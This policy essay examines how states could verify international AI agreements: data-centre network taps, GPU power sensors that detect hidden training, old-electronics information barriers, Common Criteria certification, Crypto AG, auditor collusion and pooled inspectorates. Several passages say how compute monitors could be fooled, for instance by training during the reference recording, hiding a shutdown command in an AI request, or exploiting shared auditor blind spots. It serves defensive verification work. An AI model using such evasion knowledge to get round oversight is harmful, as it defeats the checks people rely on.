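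Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap to reduce even this burden. It would cover every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, giving the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives so that the owner can recompute the hashes. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. Checking 3,200 hashes this way would give the verifier a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreported 0.1% of records, however much traffic the data centre handled.

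The owner would have to store that traffic for as long as it wanted to be able to prove compliance. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden transmitters and other unmonitored connections.

Power sensors give evidence about the work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software was trained only on declared work, meaning a model processing requests or the chip sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false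 alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the rate of false alarms on a busy chip could be as high as six an hour. Kimpson used a small model, and the operator did not adapt its attempts at disguise to the detector.

The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training. A state that can't send inspectors would have to trust someone else's recording.

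Power use is a much poorer guide to how much computation a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, took measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6%.

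Rerunning the work requires computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". The verifier could supply and guard the computers while the data centre's owner controls every connection out of the room.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests restricting the connections between groups of AI chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links between them but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to visit the data centre and keep monitoring it, but they wouldn't have to see the owner's code.

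*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that small margins of error may require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Tapping all the traffic between chips would also require changes to advanced networking hardware, much of which is proprietary.

### An Apple IIe for inspecting warheads

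Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but a full radiation measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser warns that an owner who builds the device and controls the inspection can make it "always" give "a green light".

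Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that nearly 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. Their earlier prototype used an FPGA board. Much of its software was open source, but the processor, the FPGA's configuration file and the board's circuit were proprietary.

Kütt and Glaser built the next prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts have already reconstructed the entire circuit from photographs. Kütt and Glaser argue that such limited hardware leaves little room for a backdoor. They also think it implausible that someone in the 1970s sabotaged the processor to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

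They added two circuit boards, one to power a standard radiation detector and one to digitise its signals. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the counts with a template from a trusted reference object by calculating

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the measured count in bin *i* and *T*ᵢ is the template's count. If a bin should hold 10,000 gamma rays and holds 10,300, it adds 9 to the total. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit.

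Kütt and Glaser tested the machine on small laboratory sources, not warheads. The valid object was a cobalt-60 source, and the invalid one was the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. The software took up only about 4,000 bytes.

They still needed a way to prove that a chip was a genuine 6502, since someone could put a modern chip in an old package. They suggest X-ray microscopy or proof of the part's age. The 6502 was made with 8-micrometre technology, so even infrared photography might be sharp enough to reveal a substitute.

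Electronics this old would be too slow to monitor an AI chip directly. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second, so an 800-gigabit network link would deliver 100,000 bytes in each cycle. Even Kimpson's current probe took about 200,000 readings a second, ten times as many as the Apple could accept. But old parts might suit a small, slow task, such as comparing the yes-or-no decisions of two guarantee processors. The one circuit that both blocs have to trust would then use the simplest electronics.

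### What a relying state still can't check

| Design | What becomes easier | What a relying state still can't check | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, separate processor | Reading the design and rebuilding the firmware | Whether the silicon matches, and what the AI chip hides | Chip designer or network card maker |
| FPGA | Rebuilding and rearranging the logic | The loading circuitry, and the maker's tools if they are closed | Guarantee processor's designer |
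| Processors from rival blocs | Relying on rivalry instead of inspection | Secret collusion, and subtle flaws in the shared specification | Both blocs |
| Enclosure made by the other side | Trusting that owners can't open their own enclosures | Whether the maker has a secret way in, or a private deal with the owner | Both blocs |
| Taps and sensors | Using devices from a trusted supplier | Unknown data centres, small amounts of hidden work, and recordings it didn't witness | Data centre's owner |
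| Old electronics | Inspecting nearly the whole device | Anything that needs a fast processor | Governance hardware's designer |

A state worried about a neighbour's compliance would gain most from taps and sensors, if it could get them into the neighbour's data centres. It should also negotiate for the right to witness the reference recordings and to choose some of the random checks itself. If it can't get access, with processors from rival blocs it at least wouldn't have to trust the neighbour's own hardware.

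A state buying chips for its hospitals has more control because it owns the data centre. It could ask for a small guarantee processor on an FPGA with open tools, so that its own engineers could reconfigure the processor. It could also put a gateway from a supplier it trusts between the data centre and the internet. The gateway would stop many remote shutdown commands, though an attacker might hide one in an ordinary request to an AI model.

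None of these designs would reveal a timer hidden in the AI chip. The state could limit the damage by buying from two chip designers, so that a timer in one design would not shut down every machine.

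## Relying on someone else's audit

Even a state that chooses the simplest available design has to rely on another party's audit, in place of its own, for most of the silicon and the factory. This is called *delegated trust*. States have done it with ordinary security products for decades, mostly through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Many of them also bought encryption machines from a company in neutral Switzerland and learned decades later that intelligence agencies had owned it.

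### What to ask of an auditor

A state that relies on someone else's audit should first ask whether the auditors are competent, meaning that they have found the kind of flaw it fears in similar hardware. Their failures are as useful to know about as their successes, because the state can allow for misses when it decides how many chips to examine. The Bochum team published its misses, but a state can't make this allowance for a laboratory that publishes only its successes.

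Competent auditors also need access to the layout, the factory and chips that the supplier didn't choose. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state may fear that what it reveals to show compliance will make it less secure. Suppliers and host governments have similar fears, so they may grant access only to auditors who promise secrecy, and the auditors who know the most can then tell very little to a state relying on their audit.

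Auditors' independence depends on who can punish them for reporting bad news. Funding is only part of this, since Britain's evaluation centre kept finding fault with Huawei's code even though Huawei funded the centre. A state relying on someone else's audit should find out who can cancel the auditors' contract, withdraw their security clearances or delay their report.

An auditor that is independent of the chipmaker may still not share the interests of the state relying on its audit. An American agency might be independent of Nvidia but have no reason to report a backdoor that only American agencies could use. The best sign of a shared interest is that the auditor's own government uses the same chips for the same purpose. A state buying chips for its hospitals would learn more from an audit by a country that already uses them in its own hospitals than from one by a country that only wants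 to enforce a training limit.

The state has less need to rely on all of this if others can recheck the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to check. Anyone can run the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack that remains impractical, so nobody can check it by running it. A machine-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to confirm that it proved the right theorem.

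The evidence from a hardware audit also varies in how easily others can check it. Any competent engineer can rebuild the firmware and compare the result. Other laboratories can re-examine the images of a delayered chip, but not the layers themselves, because the first laboratory destroyed them. A state relying on the audit should ask the auditors to share the original images and to keep a few untouched chips from the same sample, in case somebody disputes the findings.

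### How the Common Criteria arrangement works

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A supplier lists the security properties it claims for a product. A licensed laboratory, which the supplier normally pays, tests those claims and examines the design. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members of the standard's recognition arrangement recognise the certificate, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each country.

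The Common Criteria website lists 36 members, half of which issue certificates and half of which only accept them.

| Issue certificates | Only accept them |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands | Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ethiopia, Finland, Greece |
| Norway, Poland, Qatar, South Korea, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Turkey, United States | Hungary, Indonesia, Israel, Jordan, New Zealand, Pakistan, Slovakia, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

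A state can choose to rely on others even when it has experts of its own. Britain helped write the criteria and issued certificates until 2019. Joining as an accepting member is much easier than becoming an issuer, which requires a trial certification observed by experts from other members. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority. Members also reassess one another periodically, which gives accepting states some evidence of each issuer's competence.

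Some members have agreed to recognise certificates from states they are on bad terms with. At least on paper, Pakistan accepts India's and Cyprus accepts Turkey's. But China and Russia are not members. China has adopted the same criteria as a national standard and certifies products under its own system. The United States and China have therefore never had to accept each other's findings under the arrangement, which an agreement on AI chips might require them to do. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, isn't a member either.

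Members have also limited how much they must accept. The criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL2, evaluators look at the basic design, run tests and search for vulnerabilities that an attacker with modest skills could exploit. The supplier doesn't have to show evaluators source code or a full circuit description until EAL4, and EAL7 requires formal methods.

According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members normally recognise certificates only up to EAL2. Recognition can extend to EAL4 if the product meets a *collaborative protection profile*, a set of requirements that an international group of experts wrote for that type of product. Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 without such a profile.

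If Singapore certified a guarantee processor at EAL6, Indonesia would have to recognise the certificate only at EAL2, a level that does not require anyone to have read the firmware. Indonesian officials could study Singapore's report and decide to believe all of it, but they would be relying on their own judgement. With a collaborative profile for guarantee processors, Indonesia would have to recognise the certificate up to EAL4, and states could start writing that profile before the hardware exists.

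The European Union's newer scheme, the EUCC, extends the same criteria. *one year of eucc*, a blog post by atsec, a company that tests and certifies products, reports that the EU's old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EUCC is now the only Common Criteria scheme with mutual recognition across the EU. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high". atsec can issue certificates up to the fourth of five grades for the strength of attack that evaluators must consider, which counts as "high" and corresponds to EAL5.

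Estonia isn't a member of the worldwide arrangement, but as an EU member it can rely on EUCC certificates at the higher level. It should still check who tested and certified the product. atsec writes that its certification body has approved two of the group's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and will work with both, subject to accreditation and authorisation by the national authorities. The same corporate group would then both test and certify a product. That may be perfectly proper, but a state that wants two independent opinions would not fully get them.

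### What a certificate doesn't cover

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page recommends certified products because accredited laboratories have checked their security claims. It also warns that a certificate is not an endorsement or warranty by Canada's signals intelligence agency or any other organisation that recognises it. If a certified chip turned out to have a backdoor, a state that had relied on the certificate would have no claim against the country that issued it.

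A certificate covers the properties the supplier claimed, for one version of the product in one configuration. If the supplier never claimed that nobody else could switch off the chip, the evaluators may not have looked for an off-switch. If the supplier changes the firmware, the certificate doesn't automatically cover the new version. The evaluators work from samples and documents, so even a sound evaluation can't rule out a Trojan that a factory adds to a later batch.

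Certified products can still have serious flaws, as Estonia learned from its identity cards. A state relying on someone else's audit should read the supplier's list of claims before reading the certificate, and ask the supplier to add any missing claims that matter to it. For governance hardware, these would probably cover the custody of signing keys and every condition under which the device can stop the AI chip.

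### Crypto AG and the neutral supplier

Crypto AG, of Zug in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to governments that didn't want to buy them from a great power. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, began cooperating with American intelligence in the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their names. The BND sold its share in 1993, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020, drawing on classified histories by the CIA and by German intelligence officials.

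More than 120 countries bought the machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. American codebreakers helped design the encryption methods so that they could read messages far more easily than customers realised. They also wanted any weakness to look like an honest mistake if somebody found it. The machines encrypted messages as the manuals described, so a customer who only checked that they worked would not have noticed the weakness.

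Some customers became suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that Britain had been reading its messages. Crypto AG sent a mathematician who was secretly working with the CIA. He blamed an old voice scrambler and told the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable. They kept buying from the company. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the owners. Several countries suspended purchases after the affair became public, but Iran soon started buying again.

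Argentina had asked the supplier, Crypto AG, to audit itself. It might have done better to use its own cryptographers, or those of another customer that used the same machine and had as much to lose. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had links with the West. A state that relies on others' audits can at least notice when a great power avoids a product, even if it can't see why.

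Switzerland was neutral but also had its own interests. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later benefited from this knowledge. Neutrality could help a verifier gain access to factories on both sides, but a state should still ask who ultimately owns the verifier and what the verifier's host government could learn from its work.

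### If the United States and China both accept a design

A state that relies on others to audit the hardware might trust two rival states more readily than one neutral state. If the United States and China both put the same governance hardware in their own data centres, each has presumably searched it for the other's backdoors. A third state could then use the hardware without doing its own audit.

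Aarne and Petrie use similar reasoning when they propose paired processors from rival blocs. They also suggest that a joint design process could make choices that worry no major participant. They expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations afterwards and probably to report them to an international body. Most relying states would not be major participants, and few have intelligence agencies that could join the search.

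The argument works well for a backdoor that one rival could use against the other, but less well for other flaws, because each rival looks mainly for flaws that would hurt itself. Both might tolerate a flaw that hurts only third states, even without a secret deal.

| Feature of the design | Why both rivals might accept it | Who would be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Updates need American and Chinese signatures, but nobody else's | Each can block an update aimed at itself | States with no signature |
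| Only a few advanced laboratories can open the enclosure undetected | Each guards its own data centres closely | States whose data centres foreign contractors run |
| The training limit has a loophole | Each may want room to exceed the limit | States that fear both rivals' AI |
| Exported chips run different firmware | Neither depends on the exported version | Every buyer |

The first feature would be in the published specification, so an auditor could truthfully report that the hardware did exactly what the specification required.

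A rival that found a flaw affecting third states might gain a lot by exposing it, since this would embarrass its opponent and impress potential customers. But it would have less reason to do so if it could exploit the flaw itself, or if exposing it would reveal how much its own laboratories can detect. A state relying on the audit therefore can't count on hostility between the rivals to get such flaws disclosed.

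The state can strengthen the argument by using the same hardware as the rivals. It could ask for chips with identical firmware that the factory picks at random from the run that also supplies American and Chinese data centres. A flaw in its own chips would then probably be in theirs too. It would still have to check the list of parties that can sign updates, which requires a lawyer and an engineer but no laboratory.

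### Three auditors and a shared blind spot

States often seek a second or third opinion to reduce their risk. If three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw in a design, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all three fail together, because they share a blind spot or have agreed to keep quiet. They then miss the flaw in that 5% of cases and in 0.8% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.8% of cases overall. In general, if *k* auditors each miss a flaw with probability *m*, and a common failure has probability *c*, all of them miss it with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*^*k*.

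| Auditors | Fully independent | 1% chance of a common failure | 5% chance of a common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5% chance of common failure, going from three auditors to ten lowers the chance that they all miss the flaw only from about 5.8% to just over 5%. Two auditors with a 1% chance of common failure both miss it 4.96% of the time, slightly less often than any number of auditors with a 5% chance of common failure. These figures assume that each auditor's 20% chance of missing the flaw doesn't include the common failure. If it does, the chance that three auditors all miss it is about 5.4%.

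The difference also affects how much a state should trust clean reports. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion that the design has a backdoor, and the auditors never raise false alarms. Three clean reports from fully independent auditors would reduce the suspicion to about 0.09%. With the 5% chance of common failure, it would fall only to about 0.6%, roughly seven times as high. Both figures are far below 10%, but a state that had assumed independence would be far too confident and might skip a cheap check of its own.

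Nobody has measured how often auditors of governance hardware share blind spots, so the 5% is only an illustration. There are good reasons to think the true figure isn't zero. Three laboratories may all use the same kind of microscope and so miss the same alteration, because that kind can't show it on any chip. They may have received the same false layout from the supplier, or used the same AI model to review the firmware. Even honest teams that work separately can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found.

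The risk of collusion is harder to estimate. Even excellent auditors from closely allied countries may answer to governments that share intelligence with one another. A state that relies on others' audits and can pay for one more should therefore give priority to a different method and a different allegiance over a more famous laboratory. For example, if it already has image analyses from Germany and the Netherlands, it might learn more from a source-code review in India than from a third set of images from France.

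### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026 most of the world's governments had to rely on others in this way. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other parts of the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The three government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

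Britain confirmed the news the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, but he would not name the algorithms.

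The companies identified themselves on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027.

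Outsiders therefore had statements from two companies, the US government and Britain, but not four independent audits, because the US government learned of the weaknesses from the companies and Britain learned of them from the US government. The NCSC's confirmation adds a great deal if its own cryptographers reproduced the result, but much less if they mainly reviewed what the Americans sent them. A foreign government without access to the classified exchange can't tell which happened.

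The strongest evidence is that two competing companies found the same flaws independently, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), although the companies' own wording leaves some room for doubt. However, they announced the findings together after consulting the same government.

Other governments had less information. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), an Azerbaijani news report based on one in Politico, describes EU countries as worried that the United States was not giving them full information. Officials had to assess the risks, make decisions and calm the public without enough reliable facts. Claessens (2026), in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, reports that the European Commission shared the American concern and that German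 authorities might have to shorten their own deadlines.

Independent experts couldn't supply the missing information. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had issued one short statement without technical details, and that academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. As CyberScoop points out, nobody had said publicly whether the discoveries break any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it, and some people online speculated that banking security could collapse.

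A state relying on someone else's audit had to take three claims on trust. The first, that the weaknesses are real, was easy to accept because acting on it meant doing sooner what most experts already recommended. The second, that there was no immediate threat, was riskier to accept because everyone who knew the details also had a reason to prevent panic. The third was that the new post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. Outsiders had some evidence of their own on this claim, because cryptographers around the world have studied those standards in public for years. Anyone could also read Anthropic's separate papers of 30 November on the type of mathematics behind some of those standards.

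No one has named the affected algorithms, so the episode provides no evidence about whether the signatures that protect the firmware on AI chips are secure. The companies also had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing their methods could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Auditors who found a flaw in a guarantee processor's signature check would also have to decide whether to publish it. Owners could use a published flaw to escape the rules, but if the auditors told only their own government, that government could use the flaw against everyone else's chips.

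Before relying on foreign auditors, a state could ask them to promise in writing to tell it about any serious flaw on the same day they tell their own government. It could also ask for a way to test any flaw they report. If the auditors said they could forge firmware signatures, for example, the state could choose a harmless piece of test code at random and ask them to sign it without using the real key. A valid signature would confirm the flaw without revealing the method. The test wouldn't work for a weakness that is still theoretical, and it can't show that auditors who report no flaws are telling the truth.

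## Pooling experts among states

A state that relies on someone else's audit has little say in how the auditors work. Several such states could instead each contribute a few engineers, share a laboratory and set the rules themselves. No group of states has done this for governance hardware, but some have pooled experts to check nuclear material, warheads, underground explosions and ciphers.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

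Brazil and Argentina once had rival nuclear programmes, and outsiders feared that one or both would build a bomb. In 1991 they founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to check that neither country diverted nuclear material to weapons. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), a commission with two members from each country governs the agency. Six Argentines and six Brazilians plan and evaluate the inspections, and the two most senior swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year.

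ABACC's inspectors work part-time. In 2024 it had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines on its list, all employed in the two countries' nuclear industries. Inspectors from each country inspect sites in the other. That year 55 of them carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs. In 2025 ABACC made 119 inspections.

Marzo's *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, describes this in practice. Marco Marzo, who later became ABACC's secretary, was then the Brazilian member of its two-person planning team. ABACC tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who checked the books and measurements, with someone who knew that type of plant and would notice an undeclared change to it. When Marzo's Argentine colleague planned a surprise inspection in Brazil, Marzo learned only that it would happen within about four weeks. The operator of Brazil's enrichment plant could keep the inspectors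 waiting for at most two hours.

When one operator refused to give the inspectors some information, the inspectors reported that they could not reach a conclusion. ABACC faxed all four commissioners, the matter reached the country's president, and a week later the agency had the information it needed. By contrast, Marzo said, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global nuclear inspectorate, might not meet for three months.

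ABACC and the IAEA inspect the same sites under an agreement they signed with the two countries in 1991. According to a United Nations document, this agreement also fulfils both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two inspectorates must avoid duplicating each other's work but reach independent conclusions, and Marzo pointed out that these aims conflict. In the early years, five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium. IAEA staff used ABACC's measuring instruments only when their own broke. The two agencies now share cameras, measuring systems and software for auditing records.

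*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) puts ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year. Argentina and Brazil split this equally, even though 71% of the inspection days in 2024 were in Brazil. Marzo said that the two governments paid the inspectors' salaries separately, so the full cost may be higher. ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so it can send Brazilian samples to Argentina and Argentine samples to Brazil.

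ABACC would be a good model for two neighbours that worry about each other's data centres, because each could respond to obstruction by obstructing the other's inspectors. States that buy the same foreign chips have less leverage, because they would be inspecting a company in a third country whose only reason to let them in is to keep their business. Two ABACC directors also told Dunlap that the agency had depended on compatible technical systems, mutual confidence and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The confidence grew first among engineers and only later among politicians.

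### Norway and Britain rehearse dismantling a warhead

In 2007, British and Norwegian laboratories began working out how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. They did this even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway get such weapons. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the information barrier that the two countries designed together, an earlier relative of the Apple IIe device. Each country built one. It showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared radioactive material and a red light if not. The barrier consisted of standard modules, so inspectors could ask the host to swap some out and then take those away to examine.

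They tested the barriers in Norway in June 2009, after a preparatory visit in December 2008. To avoid revealing weapons secrets, the countries reversed roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a nuclear bomb, and Britain played "Luvania", which sent the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for plutonium. Torland supplied the seals for the containers and doors, so the inspectors added glitter in adhesive to each one and photographed the random pattern. If Torland had replaced a seal, the pattern would have changed.

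The barrier worked all four times they used it. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams finished with high confidence that they had met their obligations. However, no measurement could prove that the object presented at the start was a real bomb. Specialists call this the *initialization problem*.

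In December 2010, Norway played the role of inspector at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British hosts had instructions to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors received no building plans and could not find out how the containers were made. They left with an incomplete picture of the facility and no suitable inspection strategy. Britain can share much more with the United States, because a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear weapons information for their joint verification research (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017).

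The British and Norwegian teams also learned to separate trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Relations became friendlier as the exercises went on, and the teams warn that inspectors can mistake trust for confidence.

The exercises suggest that a relying state can help design and test inspection tools for chips without seeing any secret design. It would face its own initialization problem, because it would have to know that the chips in the laboratory are the same as those in the data centre. More states have since joined the work on warheads, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes a partnership of 25 countries.

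### Two decades of shared seismology

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a ban on nuclear tests needed seismologists who could tell the two apart. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives an early example of why other states might not want to leave this to the nuclear powers. After the first fully contained underground test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic signals had reached no further than 400 km. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km based on one record from Alaska. That record contained many similar signals from the same day, so the new figure wasn't very reliable either.

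Experts met occasionally in Geneva until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. In July 1976 the disarmament conference there set up an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts, which met regularly under a series of limited mandates. Its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, and from countries outside both blocs, such as Sweden, India and Egypt.

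The group designed a system with two levels of data. Each seismic station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, to all participants. If an event looked suspicious, anyone could request the full recording. The group tested the first level worldwide in 1984 and both levels in 1991. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the results, so no single country controlled the interpretation.

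A third test, which Ringdal (1996) describes as the culmination of the group's work, began full operation in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty's monitoring network now has about 300 stations of all types, six of them in Norway, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute.

States that audit chips together could copy the two levels by sharing a short report on every sampled chip and supplying the original images on request. They could also run trials on ordinary commercial chips before any agreement exists. But auditors can't examine a chip unless somebody gives them one, whereas Sweden could record a Soviet test without Soviet permission because seismic waves cross borders.

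### The experts who turned down Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices such as sensors. It then tried to get them included in an international standard for lightweight encryption. The decision was up to a committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, where national delegations send experts and vote.

Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel were resisting the ciphers. They remembered Dual_EC_DRBG and suspected that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The NSA withdrew all but the strongest versions. It said it knew of no way to exploit the ciphers and that more than 70 papers by outside researchers supported their security. Some delegates still complained that the agency had not properly explained its design choices. In April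 2018 the committee cancelled the project after it failed to win the large majority that ISO's rules require.

The delegates had refused to vouch for a design whose author they distrusted and whose reasoning they found incomplete, even though nobody had found a backdoor or broken the full ciphers. A group of relying states could adopt the same rule and make the supplier justify each unusual choice before they accept the hardware. Acting together would help because a supplier can ignore one small customer more easily than ten.

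But the refusal had limited effect. Later in 2018, ISO and IEC published standards for radio tags that had gone through a different committee and included both ciphers. If a supplier can take rejected hardware to another group of states, the first group needs to publish its reasons for rejecting it.

### Rules for a joint audit

States that want to audit chips together would have to settle at least five matters before they hire anyone.

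| Choice | What others have done | A possible rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The seismic experts came from both Cold War blocs | States that use the same hardware and belong to more than one alliance |
| Who pays | Brazil and Argentina pay equal shares | Half in equal shares, half according to chips bought |
| Who picks the samples | ABACC kept Marzo out of planning surprise inspections in Brazil | A public random draw, run by members without close ties to the supplier |
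| Who sees confidential designs | Norway helped to build the barrier without seeing warhead data | A few cleared staff from several states |
| How members report disagreement | ABACC and the IAEA reach separate conclusions | Each national team publishes its own finding, and nobody has a veto |

The confidential layout is the hardest item to share. The members could write the comparison software together and run it in a sealed room, on computers where the supplier has loaded the layout. All members would see whether the chip matched, but only cleared staff would see where any mismatch was. Like the British and Norwegian engineers, the members would have to check the computers as well as the code.

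Each team should report its findings separately because a vote could hide a real flaw. If one of ten teams finds a backdoor that the others can reproduce, its report should outweigh the nine that found no flaw. A unanimity rule would let the supplier's closest ally block publication.

### Proposals for AI chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America. These authorities would handle disputes, adapt standards to local law and check that chips comply with the rules. The paper also proposes "compliance consortia", in which smaller states would share expertise and equipment, but neither the authorities nor the consortia exist yet.

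The model for the consortia is the regional Internet registries, which allocate Internet addresses and live mainly on members' fees. This model suits the less demanding levels of auditing, such as checking signatures and keeping records of attestations, better than running a laboratory. The African registry, AFRINIC, shows that one determined member can paralyse a shared body. In 2021 a court in Mauritius froze its bank accounts during a dispute with a member over addresses, and in 2023 the registry went into receivership.

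Chatham House's suggestion that middle powers specialise could extend to audits. Japan might photograph the chips, for example, while India reviews the firmware. No such coalition exists. If one did, each member would depend on the others for part of the evidence, so a second country should repeat some of each specialist's work.

Government AI safety institutes, which test AI models, already cooperate through an international network that nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. In joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, the institutes compared how they tested the same models, including tests in several languages and tests of models acting as agents. The exercises gave them practice in agreeing on methods and explaining different results, but did not involve taking chips apart.

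### A shared laboratory for ten states

Suppose that ten states set up a laboratory to check one design of guarantee processor, made with 28 nm or older technology. It employs 50 people:

- 20 review the design and firmware and rerun proofs
- 10 prepare and photograph chips
- 8 analyse the images
- 5 test devices and guard the samples
- 7 handle security, law and administration

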